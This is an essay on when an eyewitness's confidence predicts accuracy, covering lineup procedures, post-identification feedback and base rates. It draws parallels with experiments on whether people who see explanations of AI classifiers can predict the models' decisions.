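A witness who saw a robber from across a dark car park will be less accurate on average than one who stood beside him. But she may realise that her memory is poor and be confident less often, so when she is confident, she may be just as accurate as the closer witness. This is the idea behind the *likelihood-ratio account*, which Semmler and colleagues applied to eyewitnesses in 2018.

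The account uses a standard model of recognition, in which each face in the lineup matches the witness's memory to some degree. The culprit's face usually produces a stronger match than an innocent person's, but the two ranges overlap. The witness picks the face with the strongest match if that match passes a threshold, and reports medium or high confidence if it passes higher thresholds. In an example from Wixted and Wells, the match passes the highest threshold for 37% of culprits and 2% of innocent people, so with equal numbers of each, about 95% of high-confidence identifications are right. The match passes only the lowest threshold for 13% of culprits and 9% of innocent people, so only about 59% of low-confidence identifications are right.

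Poor viewing brings the two ranges closer together. If the witness kept her thresholds where they were, more of her confident choices would be wrong. The likelihood-ratio account predicts that she will raise the threshold for high confidence. The likelihood ratio, L, is the number of times more probable a given strength of match is for the culprit than for an innocent person. If both ranges are bell curves of equal width, the match she needs to reach a ratio of L is

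x = ln(L) / d + d / 2

where x is measured from the average innocent face, in standard deviations, and d is the distance between the two averages. Suppose she claims high confidence only when L is at least 20. With a good memory (d = 2), she needs a match of about 2.5, and about 31% of culprits produce one. With a poor memory (d = 1), she needs about 3.5, and only 0.6% of culprits do. For equal numbers of culprits and innocent people, her accuracy at high confidence falls only from about 98% to 96%. Had she left the threshold at 2.5, it would have fallen to about 91%. The price of staying accurate is that she can hardly ever be confident.

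The experiment by Ayala and colleagues showed much the same pattern. Participants saw the culprit from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet. The share who made a high-confidence identification fell from 33% at 10 feet to less than 3% at 210 feet. Suspect accuracy at high confidence stayed very high over most of this range but dropped to 89% at 210 feet. When Wixted and Mickes fitted the model to each distance separately, they found that the threshold for high confidence did rise as memory got worse.

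Other studies have found a larger drop. In 2020 Lockamyeir and colleagues reported that suspect accuracy at high confidence was about 97% for participants who saw the culprit from 3 metres, but only 63% for those who saw him from 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes reply that the 63% is based on about 19 identifications from 1,194 people, so a few careless participants could have greatly affected it. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the 89% at 210 feet, which is based on only 33 identifications. That is too few to establish that accuracy stays high under very bad conditions.

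In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025), 842 children and 213 adults watched a minor theft in a virtual-reality headset for either 6 or 34 seconds. Memory was weak in every group, even after the longer exposure, and high confidence did not indicate high accuracy. But too few adults made a confident identification to plot how their confidence related to accuracy. For adults, the experiment supports the prediction that confidence becomes rare, but it does not show whether the few confident people are right.

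Moore and colleagues also note that ordinary people often disagree with experts about how viewing conditions affect memory, which makes it doubtful that witnesses can adjust their thresholds accurately. They list earlier studies in which accuracy at high confidence fell below 95%, the level they take Wixted and Wells to have promised. Part of the disagreement is over this standard, since a juror might still find an accuracy of 89% very useful.

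Whether a poor view makes confident witnesses less accurate also depends on the measure. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi reanalysed the Houston lineups in 2021 and found that 87% of confident choices were of the suspect when the witness had a good view, compared with 71% when the view was poor. They concluded that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes point out that this measure counts choices of fillers, which a court doesn't need to worry about. In the Ayala data, conditions with similar percentages (88% and 73%) had suspect accuracies of 98% and 96%.

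Wixted and Mickes are right that a court should look at suspect accuracy, but Giacona and colleagues are right that witnesses can be overconfident. At 210 feet in the Ayala experiment, almost half of the choices made with at least 90% confidence were fillers. Suspect accuracy was still 89%, because most of the wrong choices were fillers rather than innocent suspects. People therefore seem to adjust their confidence in the direction the likelihood-ratio account predicts, but they don't adjust it enough. This would matter a great deal for a judgement without fillers, such as a prediction about an AI model.

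### Should confidence decide a case?

The argument over what to tell courts has been more heated. In *Convicting with confidence*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) object to what they call the "confidence trumps all" message. They accept that low confidence at the first identification is a warning sign, and both sides distrust confidence that a witness first expresses in the courtroom. But they argue that some researchers, including Wixted, have put too much weight on high confidence at the first identification and have misdescribed the evidence from wrongful convictions.

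That evidence comes from Brandon Garrett's study of the first 250 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after conviction. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 190 of these convictions, and Garrett obtained trial records for 161. In 34 of those 161 (21%), witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64 (40%), they had originally picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. Wixted and two colleagues wrote in 2018 that no mistaken witness in these cases had been highly confident at the first test. Berkowitz and colleagues answer that nobody can know this. Full recordings of the identification existed in only four cases, and in the rest Garrett had to rely on what witnesses remembered at trial, if anyone asked them.

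Berkowitz and colleagues are right about the records, but even perfect records of these cases couldn't settle how far to trust a confident witness. A jury needs to know how often confident witnesses are mistaken. Calculating that takes both the number of confident witnesses who were mistaken, which the records would show, and the number who were right, which they would not.

Their other objections bear more directly on the 97%. A witness's memory can change before the police show her a lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who sees a man's photograph in a newspaper report of a similar assault, becomes convinced that this man punched him, and then confidently picks him out of a lineup. The lineup may be fair, but the clerk could be recognising the photograph. They also cite research in which people with a poor general ability to recognise faces were right only about 60% of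 the time when they were 100% confident. An average over all witnesses can hide a group like this, and a juror usually doesn't know whether the witness belongs to it.

Wixted and Mickes replied with two colleagues in 2022, and in their 2025 paper they again reject "confidence trumps all" as a description of their position. They say each case needs its own analysis, including other clues such as how quickly the witness decided and how she explained her choice. They also agree that confidence is unlikely to be reliable if something has contaminated the witness's memory before the first test. This is more cautious than Wixted's testimony at a 2019 trial, where he called initial confidence the most important factor, according to Berkowitz and colleagues. The two sides now seem to differ mainly over how often real cases meet the conditions for trusting initial confidence. Science Focus' *Decades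 of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* reports that many researchers now support Wixted's view, but that Elizabeth Loftus, one of Berkowitz's co-authors, still thinks he overstates the accuracy of memory.

### How many lineups contain the culprit?

Every accuracy figure so far also depends on something that has nothing to do with the witness's memory. In most of the experiments, half the lineups contained the culprit. If the police put people in lineups on a hunch, far fewer will, and a larger share of the suspects whom witnesses identify will be innocent. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

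odds of guilt after the identification = odds of guilt before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often witnesses identify a guilty suspect than an innocent one at a given level of confidence. When half the lineups contain the culprit, the odds that the suspect is guilty start at 1, so an accuracy of 97% implies a ratio of 97 to 3, or about 32, and an accuracy of 64% implies a ratio of about 1.8. The table applies these two ratios, taken from the Houston estimates, to other proportions of lineups containing the culprit.

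| Lineups that contain the culprit | Suspect accuracy at high confidence | Suspect accuracy at low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99% | 84% |
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 25% | 92% | 37% |
| 10% | 78% | 16% |

As fewer lineups contain the culprit, high-confidence identifications remain reliable until culprits become rare, while a suspect identified with low confidence is soon probably innocent. The calibration figures would fall too, because more lineups without the culprit mean more chances to pick the wrong person. The proportion of real lineups that contain the culprit may well be low. Wixted and Wells cite a national survey in which more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence before putting someone in a lineup. In a study of 306 lineups in northern California, there was no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases and minimal evidence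 in another 30%.

The proportion of suspects who are guilty can change again before trial. Suppose witnesses identify 10,000 suspects with high confidence and 98% of these suspects are guilty. If 97% of the guilty plead guilty and all 200 innocent people go to trial, only 294 guilty defendants will be tried. About 40% of the defendants at trial will then be innocent, even though the witnesses are as reliable as before. Wixted and Wells chose these numbers for illustration, and under other assumptions they consider, 96% of the defendants at trial would be guilty. But an expert could badly mislead a jury by saying that confident witnesses are right 98% of the time.

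The same arithmetic applies to predictions about an AI model. A researcher might study a set of requests, half of which the model refuses, and find that 97% of her confident predictions of refusal are correct. She then moves to the harmless but alarming requests, of which Llama-3.3 refused only 5.4%. If she can still tell which requests will be refused as well as before, and applies the same standard for being confident, only about 65% of her confident predictions of refusal will be correct.

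## What makes an eyewitness's confidence informative or worthless?

Confident witnesses are usually right about a suspect when the police run a fair lineup and immediately ask them how confident they are. Jurors often hear witnesses state their confidence much later. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her. The jury convicted him largely because of her testimony, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

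Thompson had been much less sure at the start. According to Wixted and Wells, she hesitated over the police photographs for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police gave her the impression that she had chosen correctly, and her confidence grew. Wixted and Wells argue that the legal system, not Thompson, made the key mistake by ignoring how unsure she had been.

Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, reviewed the research on lineups for the American Psychology/Law Society and recommended better ways to run them. Wixted and Wells take five rules from that work and call them the *pristine conditions*. When the police follow all five, a witness's first statement of confidence is highly informative:

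1. Only one person in the lineup is a suspect, and the rest are fillers.
2. The suspect does not stand out.
3. The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
4. The person running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
5. The witness states her confidence when she makes the identification.

The reasoning behind the rules comes from experimental science. In 1990 Gary Wells and a colleague pointed out that police who run a lineup are testing a hypothesis, such as that number four is guilty, and that the witness's choice is their data. That choice is weak evidence if it could not have contradicted the hypothesis, or if the witness could tell which choice the police hoped for.

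### Fillers that can catch a guess

Wixted and Wells compare a lineup containing only suspects to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer. Suppose 60 witnesses recognise nobody but choose someone anyway. In a fair lineup with one suspect and five fillers, about 50 will pick a filler, and the police will know those witnesses are mistaken. In a lineup of six suspects, all 60 will pick a suspect, and the police won't be able to tell from the result that they were guessing.

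Everyone in Thompson's photo lineup was a suspect. The police later showed her a live lineup with Cotton and fillers, but she had already picked out his photograph. The actual rapist, Bobby Poole, was in neither lineup.

Fillers help only if a witness who is guessing might choose them. If she has described a tall, thin man with dark hair and a moustache, and only the suspect fits, she can pick him out from her own description without remembering his face. A stranger who had read the description could do the same, which is why researchers gave the Houston lineups to people who had seen no crime. Poor fillers can also make a mistaken witness more confident. In 2011 Charman, Wells and Joy reported a "dud effect", in which adding people who looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses surer of an innocent person who resembled him, presumably because the innocent person seemed a better match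 by comparison.

Resemblance causes a harder problem when it is the reason the police suspect someone in the first place. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. The victim helped make a composite sketch of her attacker, which led the police to McAlister. He looked strikingly like the real attacker, a serial rapist. The victim then identified McAlister, and no other evidence at the trial linked him to the crime.

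McAlister matched the sketch and the victim recognised him, but both depended on the same memory, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent pieces of evidence. Anyone the police found by looking for a man like the one in the sketch would probably have resembled the victim's memory of her attacker, whether or not he was guilty. Her recognising McAlister therefore added little to the case against him. An AI researcher makes a similar mistake if she searches a model for a feature that looks like refusal and then counts the resemblance as evidence that the feature causes refusals.

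Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch, even if this means departing from the witness's verbal description. Everyone in the lineup then looks like the culprit, so an innocent suspect no longer stands out and the witness has to rely on whatever else she remembers. They recommend the same for suspects found through surveillance images, which they expect to become more common. People are poor at matching a stranger to such an image, even a sharp one.

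Wixted and Wells found no DNA exoneration in which an innocent person had resembled the culprit purely by chance. The danger of such a resemblance seems to come mainly from how the police find their suspects. Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations in which a mistaken eyewitness had contributed to the conviction. In 321 of them (46%), the police first suspected the person because of an eyewitness's memory. For example, the witness might have described him, or noticed him in the street and called the police. A later lineup may then partly repeat the original mistake, and the witness's confidence would be weak evidence of his guilt.

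### A warning that the culprit may be absent

Witnesses often come to a lineup intending to find the culprit, and they may feel they have failed if they choose nobody. Yet "none of them" was the correct answer in every mistaken identification that DNA testing has overturned. The warning tells witnesses they are allowed to give this answer.

An officer can easily undo the warning before the lineup begins. In a 2012 experiment by Quinlivan and colleagues, leading witnesses to expect that the culprit would be present largely cancelled the effect of the later warning. These witnesses made more mistaken identifications from lineups without the culprit, and they were more confident in them. An officer who phones a witness and says "We got the guy" may have the same effect, and a recording of the lineup would not include the call. Wixted and Wells know of no workable way to prevent this.

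It is less clear that confidence becomes a worse guide when witnesses are not warned that the culprit might be absent. *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* (Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, 2017), a commentary on Wixted and Wells, describes an experiment in which only some witnesses received this warning. Suspect identifications were 93% accurate in both groups, though the experiment did not record their confidence. A 2014 meta-analysis by Clark and colleagues similarly suggests that the warning has little effect on how accurate witnesses' choices are but makes them less willing to choose anyone. If so, the warning protects some innocent suspects but also causes some guilty ones to be missed, and an identification made without it may still be good evidence.

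### An administrator who does not know the suspect

In a good drug trial, the doctors who assess patients don't know who received the placebo, because their expectations could affect what they see and how they behave. Similarly, in a *double-blind* lineup, the person running it doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect. Even an honest officer who knows may react to the witness's choice without realising it.

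In *Lineup Administrators' Expectations*, Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) tested whether a lineup administrator's beliefs affect a witness's confidence. They used 52 pairs of psychology students. One student in each pair watched a video of a simulated theft, and the other, the administrator, showed her a photo lineup and asked how confident she was in her choice. The experimenters told some administrators nothing about the thief's position in the lineup and led others to believe he was number 3, 5 or 6. He was never in the lineup, so every identification was wrong.

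Witnesses who chose the person their administrator expected were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator expected nobody in particular. The administrators had instructions not to depart from a script, but videotapes showed that their tone and body language after the choice varied with what they expected. None of the administrators thought they had given any feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. A court therefore can't find out whether a witness received feedback by asking the witness and the administrator, even if both answer honestly.

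Small police departments may not have an officer who knows nothing about the case. An officer who knows who the suspect is can shuffle the photographs in folders, or have them shuffled on a laptop whose screen he can't see, so that he can't tell which one the witness is looking at. Wixted and Wells report that as recently as 2001, no American jurisdiction used double-blind lineups. When they wrote in 2017, eight states required them by law.

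An administrator who knows who the suspect is can also distort the written record. *Administrator blindness affects the recording of eyewitness lineup outcomes* (2020) compared notes by lineup administrators who knew with notes by those who did not. Independent readers of the first group's notes judged witnesses who picked the suspect to be more confident than witnesses who picked a filler. The second group's notes showed no such bias and were more likely to include a confidence statement.

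A double-blind lineup can be biased if the person running it has already run one for the same crime. In *A Problem with Double-Blind Photospread Procedures*, Douglass, Smith and Fraser-Thill (2005) had 50 administrators show photographs to an actor posing as a witness, who picked one with either high or low confidence. The administrators then showed the same photographs to a real participant, and the actor's confidence affected whom the participant picked. An administrator who has watched one witness choose has an expectation about the next, even without being told who the suspect is. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) also concludes that administrators can contaminate a double-blind lineup.

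Confidence can remain informative even when an administrator influences the witness. Mickes and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which administrators steered witnesses towards the suspect. Witnesses who correctly identified a guilty suspect were as confident as they would have been without the steering, but those who wrongly identified an innocent one were less confident, which helped to reveal the mistake. Timing may explain why Garrioch and Brimacombe's result was different. A witness who gives in to pressure before she chooses may still notice that the face doesn't match her memory. But if the administrator seems pleased after she has chosen, she has a new reason to think she was right.

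### What feedback does to confidence

Confidence can grow after an identification even if nobody comments on it. In experiments, witnesses who prepared for an expected cross-examination became more confident. Wixted and Wells suggest that rehearsing an event makes the memory more vivid and easier to recall, so it seems truer even when it is false. Witnesses also become more confident after learning that someone else picked the same person, or after seeing the person they identified again.

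*Confirming feedback*, a remark suggesting that the witness was right, perhaps does the most to make confidence uninformative. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield asked people to identify a culprit from a lineup that did not contain him, so everyone who chose was mistaken. Those who then heard "Good, you identified the suspect" immediately became much more confident than those who heard nothing. *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined studies with 7,000 participants in North America, Europe and Australia. Confirming feedback raised confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, the average mistaken witness who hears such feedback is more confident than about 84% of those who hear nothing.

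People in these experiments reported how confident they had been when they made the identification, before the feedback, so the remark had changed their memory of their own certainty. In 2000 Thompson wrote in the *New York Times* about the moment she picked out Cotton's photograph: "I was completely confident. I was sure." If the police fail to record a witness's first statement of confidence, a court can't recover it by asking her to think back. A researcher's global rating of her understanding of an AI model has the same weakness when she gives it after learning how well she did.

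Confirming feedback also makes witnesses remember getting a better view of the culprit and paying closer attention. Slides published by the National Academies put these effects at 0.58 and 0.48 standard deviations, respectively. A juror who doubts a confident witness might reasonably ask how well she saw the culprit. Her answer will seem to support her confidence, but the same feedback may have inflated both.

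Witnesses can't correct for this themselves. When Wells and Bradfield asked people whether the feedback had influenced their answers about confidence, most said no, but they had been influenced just as much as those who said yes.

Feedback raises confidence more for mistaken identifications than for correct ones. This narrows the gap between mistaken and correct witnesses, so a juror can no longer safely assume that the more confident of two witnesses is more likely to be right. The difference is probably because a witness who recognises the culprit can judge her choice by her memory of him, while one who guessed has little besides the feedback to judge by.

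Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) provide direct evidence for this explanation in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*. They showed 1,565 people a video of four football fans attacking a man at a bus station, then showed each person four lineups, two of which contained one of the attackers. After each response, participants saw one of two messages, chosen at random. One was "You did very well! This matches what most people answered." In the other, participants read that their response was unexpected and that most people had given a different one. They then rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

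The experiment tested a statistical model that estimates how often people recognise the culprit, realise that he is absent, pick someone because he stands out, or guess, and how confident they are in each case. The messages came after people had responded, so they could affect confidence but not how people had reached their response. If the model was sound, only its estimates of confidence should have changed, and that was the result.

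It also let Bell and colleagues compare how feedback affected people's confidence when they recognised and when they guessed. When people had recognised the culprit or realised that he was absent, high confidence (above 70%) was 72% as likely after the negative message as after the positive one. When they had picked someone by guessing, it was 24% as likely. Confidence therefore depended far more on the feedback when people were guessing.

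The published counts make it possible to work out what this does to the value of high confidence.

| Choices made with high confidence | After the negative message | After the positive message |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit | 242 | 375 |
| Innocent suspect | 35 | 109 |
| Filler | 117 | 388 |
| Share of all these choices that were right | 61% | 43% |
| Suspect accuracy, leaving out fillers | 87% | 77% |

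Confident choices of the culprit were about one and a half times as common after the positive message as after the negative one, but confident choices of an innocent suspect were about three times as common. The messages were assigned at random, so they contained no information about who was right. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of praise from that of discouragement. The negative message also had a drawback, since only 39% of the people who had correctly picked the culprit were still highly confident after it, compared with 60% after the positive one.

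Feedback to witnesses also affects the people who judge their testimony. In *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators*, people assessed the testimony of accurate and mistaken witnesses. They were significantly more likely to believe the accurate ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but believed both at nearly the same rate when the witnesses had heard one approving remark that confirmed their choice.

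Police can record a witness's confidence, preferably on video, before anyone's comments can influence it. This works properly only if the administrator does not know who the suspect is, because the administrator's reaction may otherwise affect even an immediate statement. In 1977 the US Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how certain a witness was at the time of the identification. Many courts nevertheless let witnesses say at trial how certain they are now.

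### When the police follow only some of the rules

Real lineups often fall between Thompson's and the ideal. Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, welcomed the joint paper by Wixted and Wells, whom they call "former adversaries". According to APS's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they also found that American police commonly follow some of the five rules but not others. This raises the question of what a court should conclude from a confident identification when police followed only some of the rules.

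Confidence is highly informative when the police follow the rules, but Mickes and colleagues argue that it can still be quite informative when the police break one. Wixted and Wells never claimed that breaking a rule makes confidence uninformative. In their own analysis, accuracy rose with confidence about as steeply in unfair lineups as in fair ones, although the most confident witnesses were less accurate in the unfair ones. Mickes and colleagues worry that judges will tell jurors to ignore confidence whenever the police have broken a rule. They think jurors would then discard useful evidence because of a checklist that has little bearing on whether the suspect is guilty.

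Mickes and colleagues also note that the checklist changes. Around 2011, researchers might have insisted on showing the photographs one at a time. By 2017, the US Department of Justice was suggesting that this might produce less accurate identifications than showing them all together. In 1999, official advice was for police to choose fillers who matched the witness's description of the culprit, but Mickes and colleagues say research has not supported this either.

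Even if a lineup was unfair, a juror can infer that a witness who was 90% sure is more reliable than one who was 60% sure, but not that the more confident witness is 97% likely to be right about the suspect, because that figure comes from fair lineups. To estimate that likelihood, she would need to know how accurate confident witnesses are when a lineup is unfair in that particular way. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that, apart from unfair lineups, researchers have not studied in detail how breaking each rule affects the accuracy of confident witnesses.

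The answer to Loftus and Greenspan's question therefore depends on which rule the police broke. On the present evidence, a missing warning is a weak reason to disregard a confident witness, but a suspect who stood out in the lineup is a strong reason to trust her less. Having no record of her confidence at the time of the lineup is worse. Mickes and colleagues doubt the value of some of the other rules, but they agree with Wixted and Wells about recording confidence. They point out that this rule concerns which statement of confidence to use, while the others concern how to run the lineup. A fair lineup does not help a juror interpret a statement of confidence that the witness first made at trial, after months of hearing that she was right.

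Low confidence is easier to interpret. Wixted and Wells hold that an identification made with low confidence at the first test carries a high risk of error under any procedure. One reason is that the best-documented faults, such as an unfair lineup or an approving administrator, tend to make witnesses more confident. If a witness is unsure despite such faults, her memory probably gives her little support. Wixted and Wells think low confidence should outweigh even excellent viewing conditions. A jury should treat an unsure witness's identification of the defendant as unreliable even if she saw the culprit for a long time, in good light, and took part in a lineup soon afterwards.

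The counts from Bell and colleagues' experiment show the same asymmetry. Feedback greatly changed the accuracy of highly confident choices but hardly affected choices made with confidence of 30% or less. Only 22% of these low-confidence choices were right after the negative message and 19% after the positive one. Among the low-confidence choices that identified a suspect, 69% were right after either message. A hesitant identification is therefore still some evidence against a suspect, but not enough to convict. In Cotton's case, the police and the court should have treated "I think this is the guy" as a warning, even though the lineup contained no fillers.

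## Do people who feel they understand an explained model predict it better?

Baer and colleagues asked 200 participants to predict the decisions of a fictitious AI model. A program generated each item and fixed its label in advance, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation would look like and could make it less correct by a chosen amount.

Each item was a jagged, random curve of 200 points, with a peak or valley added across 30 of them. The supposed AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and those with an added valley in Class B. The random curve already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not tell by eye which one had been added. A heatmap drawn over the curve showed where the added peak or valley was, but did not show the class.

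Baer and colleagues showed one group heatmaps in the right place. For the other three groups, they shifted the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the stretch that mattered. Everyone made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, then 20 test predictions without seeing the answers. Guessing would get half of the predictions right.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy in the test | People who then described the rule correctly |
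|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Average prediction accuracy was clearly lower when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but the drop at 85% was too uncertain to interpret. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time, while many of the others stayed close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right.

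People's sense of understanding fell much less. After the test, 59% of those who had seen correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. So nearly 40 of the 98 people in the latter two groups thought they understood an AI they could hardly predict. They had also just made 20 practice predictions with outcome feedback and been wrong about half the time, which should have made them doubt that they understood it.

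Some participants may have meant something modest by "understand", since a vague question can inflate ratings, as it did in the experiments with zips and pumps. When asked what pattern the AI used, more than one participant in ten described only the heatmap, writing, for instance, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Someone who thinks the AI works that way could sincerely agree that she understands it, yet be unable to tell Class A from Class B.

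### Do higher ratings pick out the better predictors?

In the group that saw fully correct heatmaps, participants who gave higher ratings of their understanding also predicted somewhat better. Participants rated five statements about the explanations, including the one about understanding, and in this group the correlations between these ratings and accuracy ranged from .28 to .43. At that strength, a person whose rating is one standard deviation above average would get roughly one or two more of the 20 predictions right. In the other three groups, most of the correlations were close to zero.

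The two lowest groups had very little skill for their ratings to reflect. If everyone in the 55% group had been equally good at the task, luck over 20 predictions would still have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the actual figure was 0.125. A low correlation in such a group can't show that people are bad at judging their own skill. Experiments with similar viewing conditions understated what eyewitnesses know for much the same reason.

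The 85% group is more telling. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.18, well above what chance would produce, so some members really did predict better than others. Yet most of their ratings were unrelated to their accuracy. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings stop being informative before predictive skill disappears. This seems plausible, but it rests on about 50 people per group, and with so few people, chance alone can shift a correlation by more than .25 in either direction. Baer and colleagues had not planned this analysis and call it exploratory.

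Baer and colleagues also divided the people with correct heatmaps into those who got at least 80% right and those who did not. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy in the higher-scoring group (.21 to .33) and almost none in the lower-scoring group. They acknowledge that splitting people by accuracy distorts its correlation with ratings, so this result adds only a little evidence. If it holds up, though, ratings are least useful for the people who most need to know that they don't understand a model.

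A researcher usually can't check how correct a heatmap from a real model is, because nobody knows the right answer to compare it with. If the pattern is real, she therefore can't tell whether to trust her feeling of understanding. Courts have this problem to a lesser degree, because a judge can find out whether the fillers in a lineup resembled the suspect.

People who predicted the model well also could not always describe its rule. Of the 23 people who got at least 80% right with correct heatmaps, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to connect the shape under the heatmap with a class without being able to put the shape into words, which is hard to do for an abstract curve. When the heatmaps were 85% correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but nine of them scored below 80%. Their heatmaps were slightly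 off, so knowing what to look for did not always help them find it. How well a researcher explains a model is therefore imperfect evidence of how well she can predict it.

### Ratings of the explanation

Baer and colleagues were not the first to find a weak link. Hase and Bansal had collected 2,166 predictions in 2020 from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and who had passed a screening test on the explanations they would use. The students predicted how models would classify film reviews, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000, with one of five kinds of explanation:

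- LIME scores the words or facts that mattered most.
- Anchor gives a short rule, such as a word whose presence nearly guarantees the classification.
- The prototype method shows a similar example that the model has learned.
- The decision boundary method shows small edits that would reverse the classification.
- The composite combines all four.

The table shows how highly the students rated each kind of explanation on a scale of 1 to 7, and how many percentage points their accuracy rose once they had it.

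| Explanation | Rating (incomes) | Change in accuracy (incomes) | Rating (reviews) | Change in accuracy (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |

Only the gain of 11.3 points is statistically significant, and each change could be off by about 9 to 13 points in either direction. The composite gives the clearest hint of a mismatch between ratings and accuracy. Students gave it the second-highest rating for incomes, perhaps because it contained so much, but it added almost nothing to their accuracy. However, LIME had the highest rating and the largest gain for incomes, so the averages don't show that ratings are useless.

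Hase and Bansal also used individual ratings to check whether students predicted more accurately after rating an explanation highly. In the counterfactual test, a student rated the explanation of an original item and then predicted the model's output for an altered version. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes.

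The ranges are too wide to prove that ratings are uninformative, though people often cite this result as proof. At the favourable end, five points per step would add up to about 30 points between an explanation rated 1 and one rated 7, which would make ratings very useful. At the other end, highly rated explanations would go with worse predictions. Hase and Bansal themselves say they have not shown that there is no association.

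One of their items suggests how someone could like an explanation and still predict badly. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation may have been right about the original review, but it applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the altered one. The model classified the altered version as negative. After seeing one or another of the explanations, 7 of 13 students predicted this, about as many as would by guessing.

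Ratings can also fail to track skill at predicting the model because the explanations didn't produce any. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 crowd workers more chance to learn. The workers guessed whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake. People are bad at spotting fake reviews (about 60% accuracy, compared with almost 90% for the models), so the workers had few habits of their own to project onto the model. After each guess during training, they could rewrite the review and see how the model's output changed, with the important words highlighted. Each person saw the model's response to about 225 versions on average.

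One simple model added up a fixed weight for each word. People who saw these weights predicted its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who saw no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For BERT, a more complex language model, none of the four kinds of explanation significantly improved on the 57.1% accuracy people reached without one.

The explanations did teach people something. Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews to make the model less confident in its label. Some participants working with BERT had studied lists of words typical of each label, taken from a simple model trained to imitate BERT. In later tests without explanations, they reversed the model's label on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never been given an explanation. They knew which words would push the model toward each label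 but apparently couldn't work out the combined effect of all the words in a review. Someone like this might reasonably say she understands the model a little, but a test of prediction alone would not measure that understanding.

Arora and colleagues did not ask people how well they felt they understood the models. Their result is still relevant to the ratings in other studies, because if an explanation leaves everyone's predictive skill close to chance, ratings of understanding will correlate only weakly with that skill, even when people rate themselves honestly.

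### Confidence in a single answer

Eyewitness researchers got their best results by asking witnesses how confident they were in a single identification as they made it. A few studies of explained models have measured confidence the same way, and some of the results are more encouraging than those for global ratings.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) introduced an image classifier that processes each part of a bird separately, so that the evidence it attributes to a wing comes from the wing. A pilot study compared its explanations with those of three other methods. Each of 33 people saw a photograph of a bird with four explanations, each giving a model's evidence for a different species. They picked the explanation they thought belonged to the true species, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

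| Method | Correct answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 43.4% | 2.95 | 2.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 2.40 | 2.54 |

With the new classifier, people were noticeably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With PDiscoFormer, they did no better than chance and were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Each row is based on 99 answers, and Tomczyk and colleagues did not test whether the gaps in confidence differ.

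These averages don't show how often confident answers are right, which is what an outsider who hears one needs to know. Of the 99 answers with the new classifier, 43 were right and 56 wrong. If everyone had rated their confidence 2 or 3, averages of 2.95 for right answers and 2.32 for wrong ones would mean that about 69% of the more confident answers were right, making confidence a fairly useful signal. If everyone had chosen 1 or 4, the same averages would mean that only about 53% were right, and confidence would be a weak signal.

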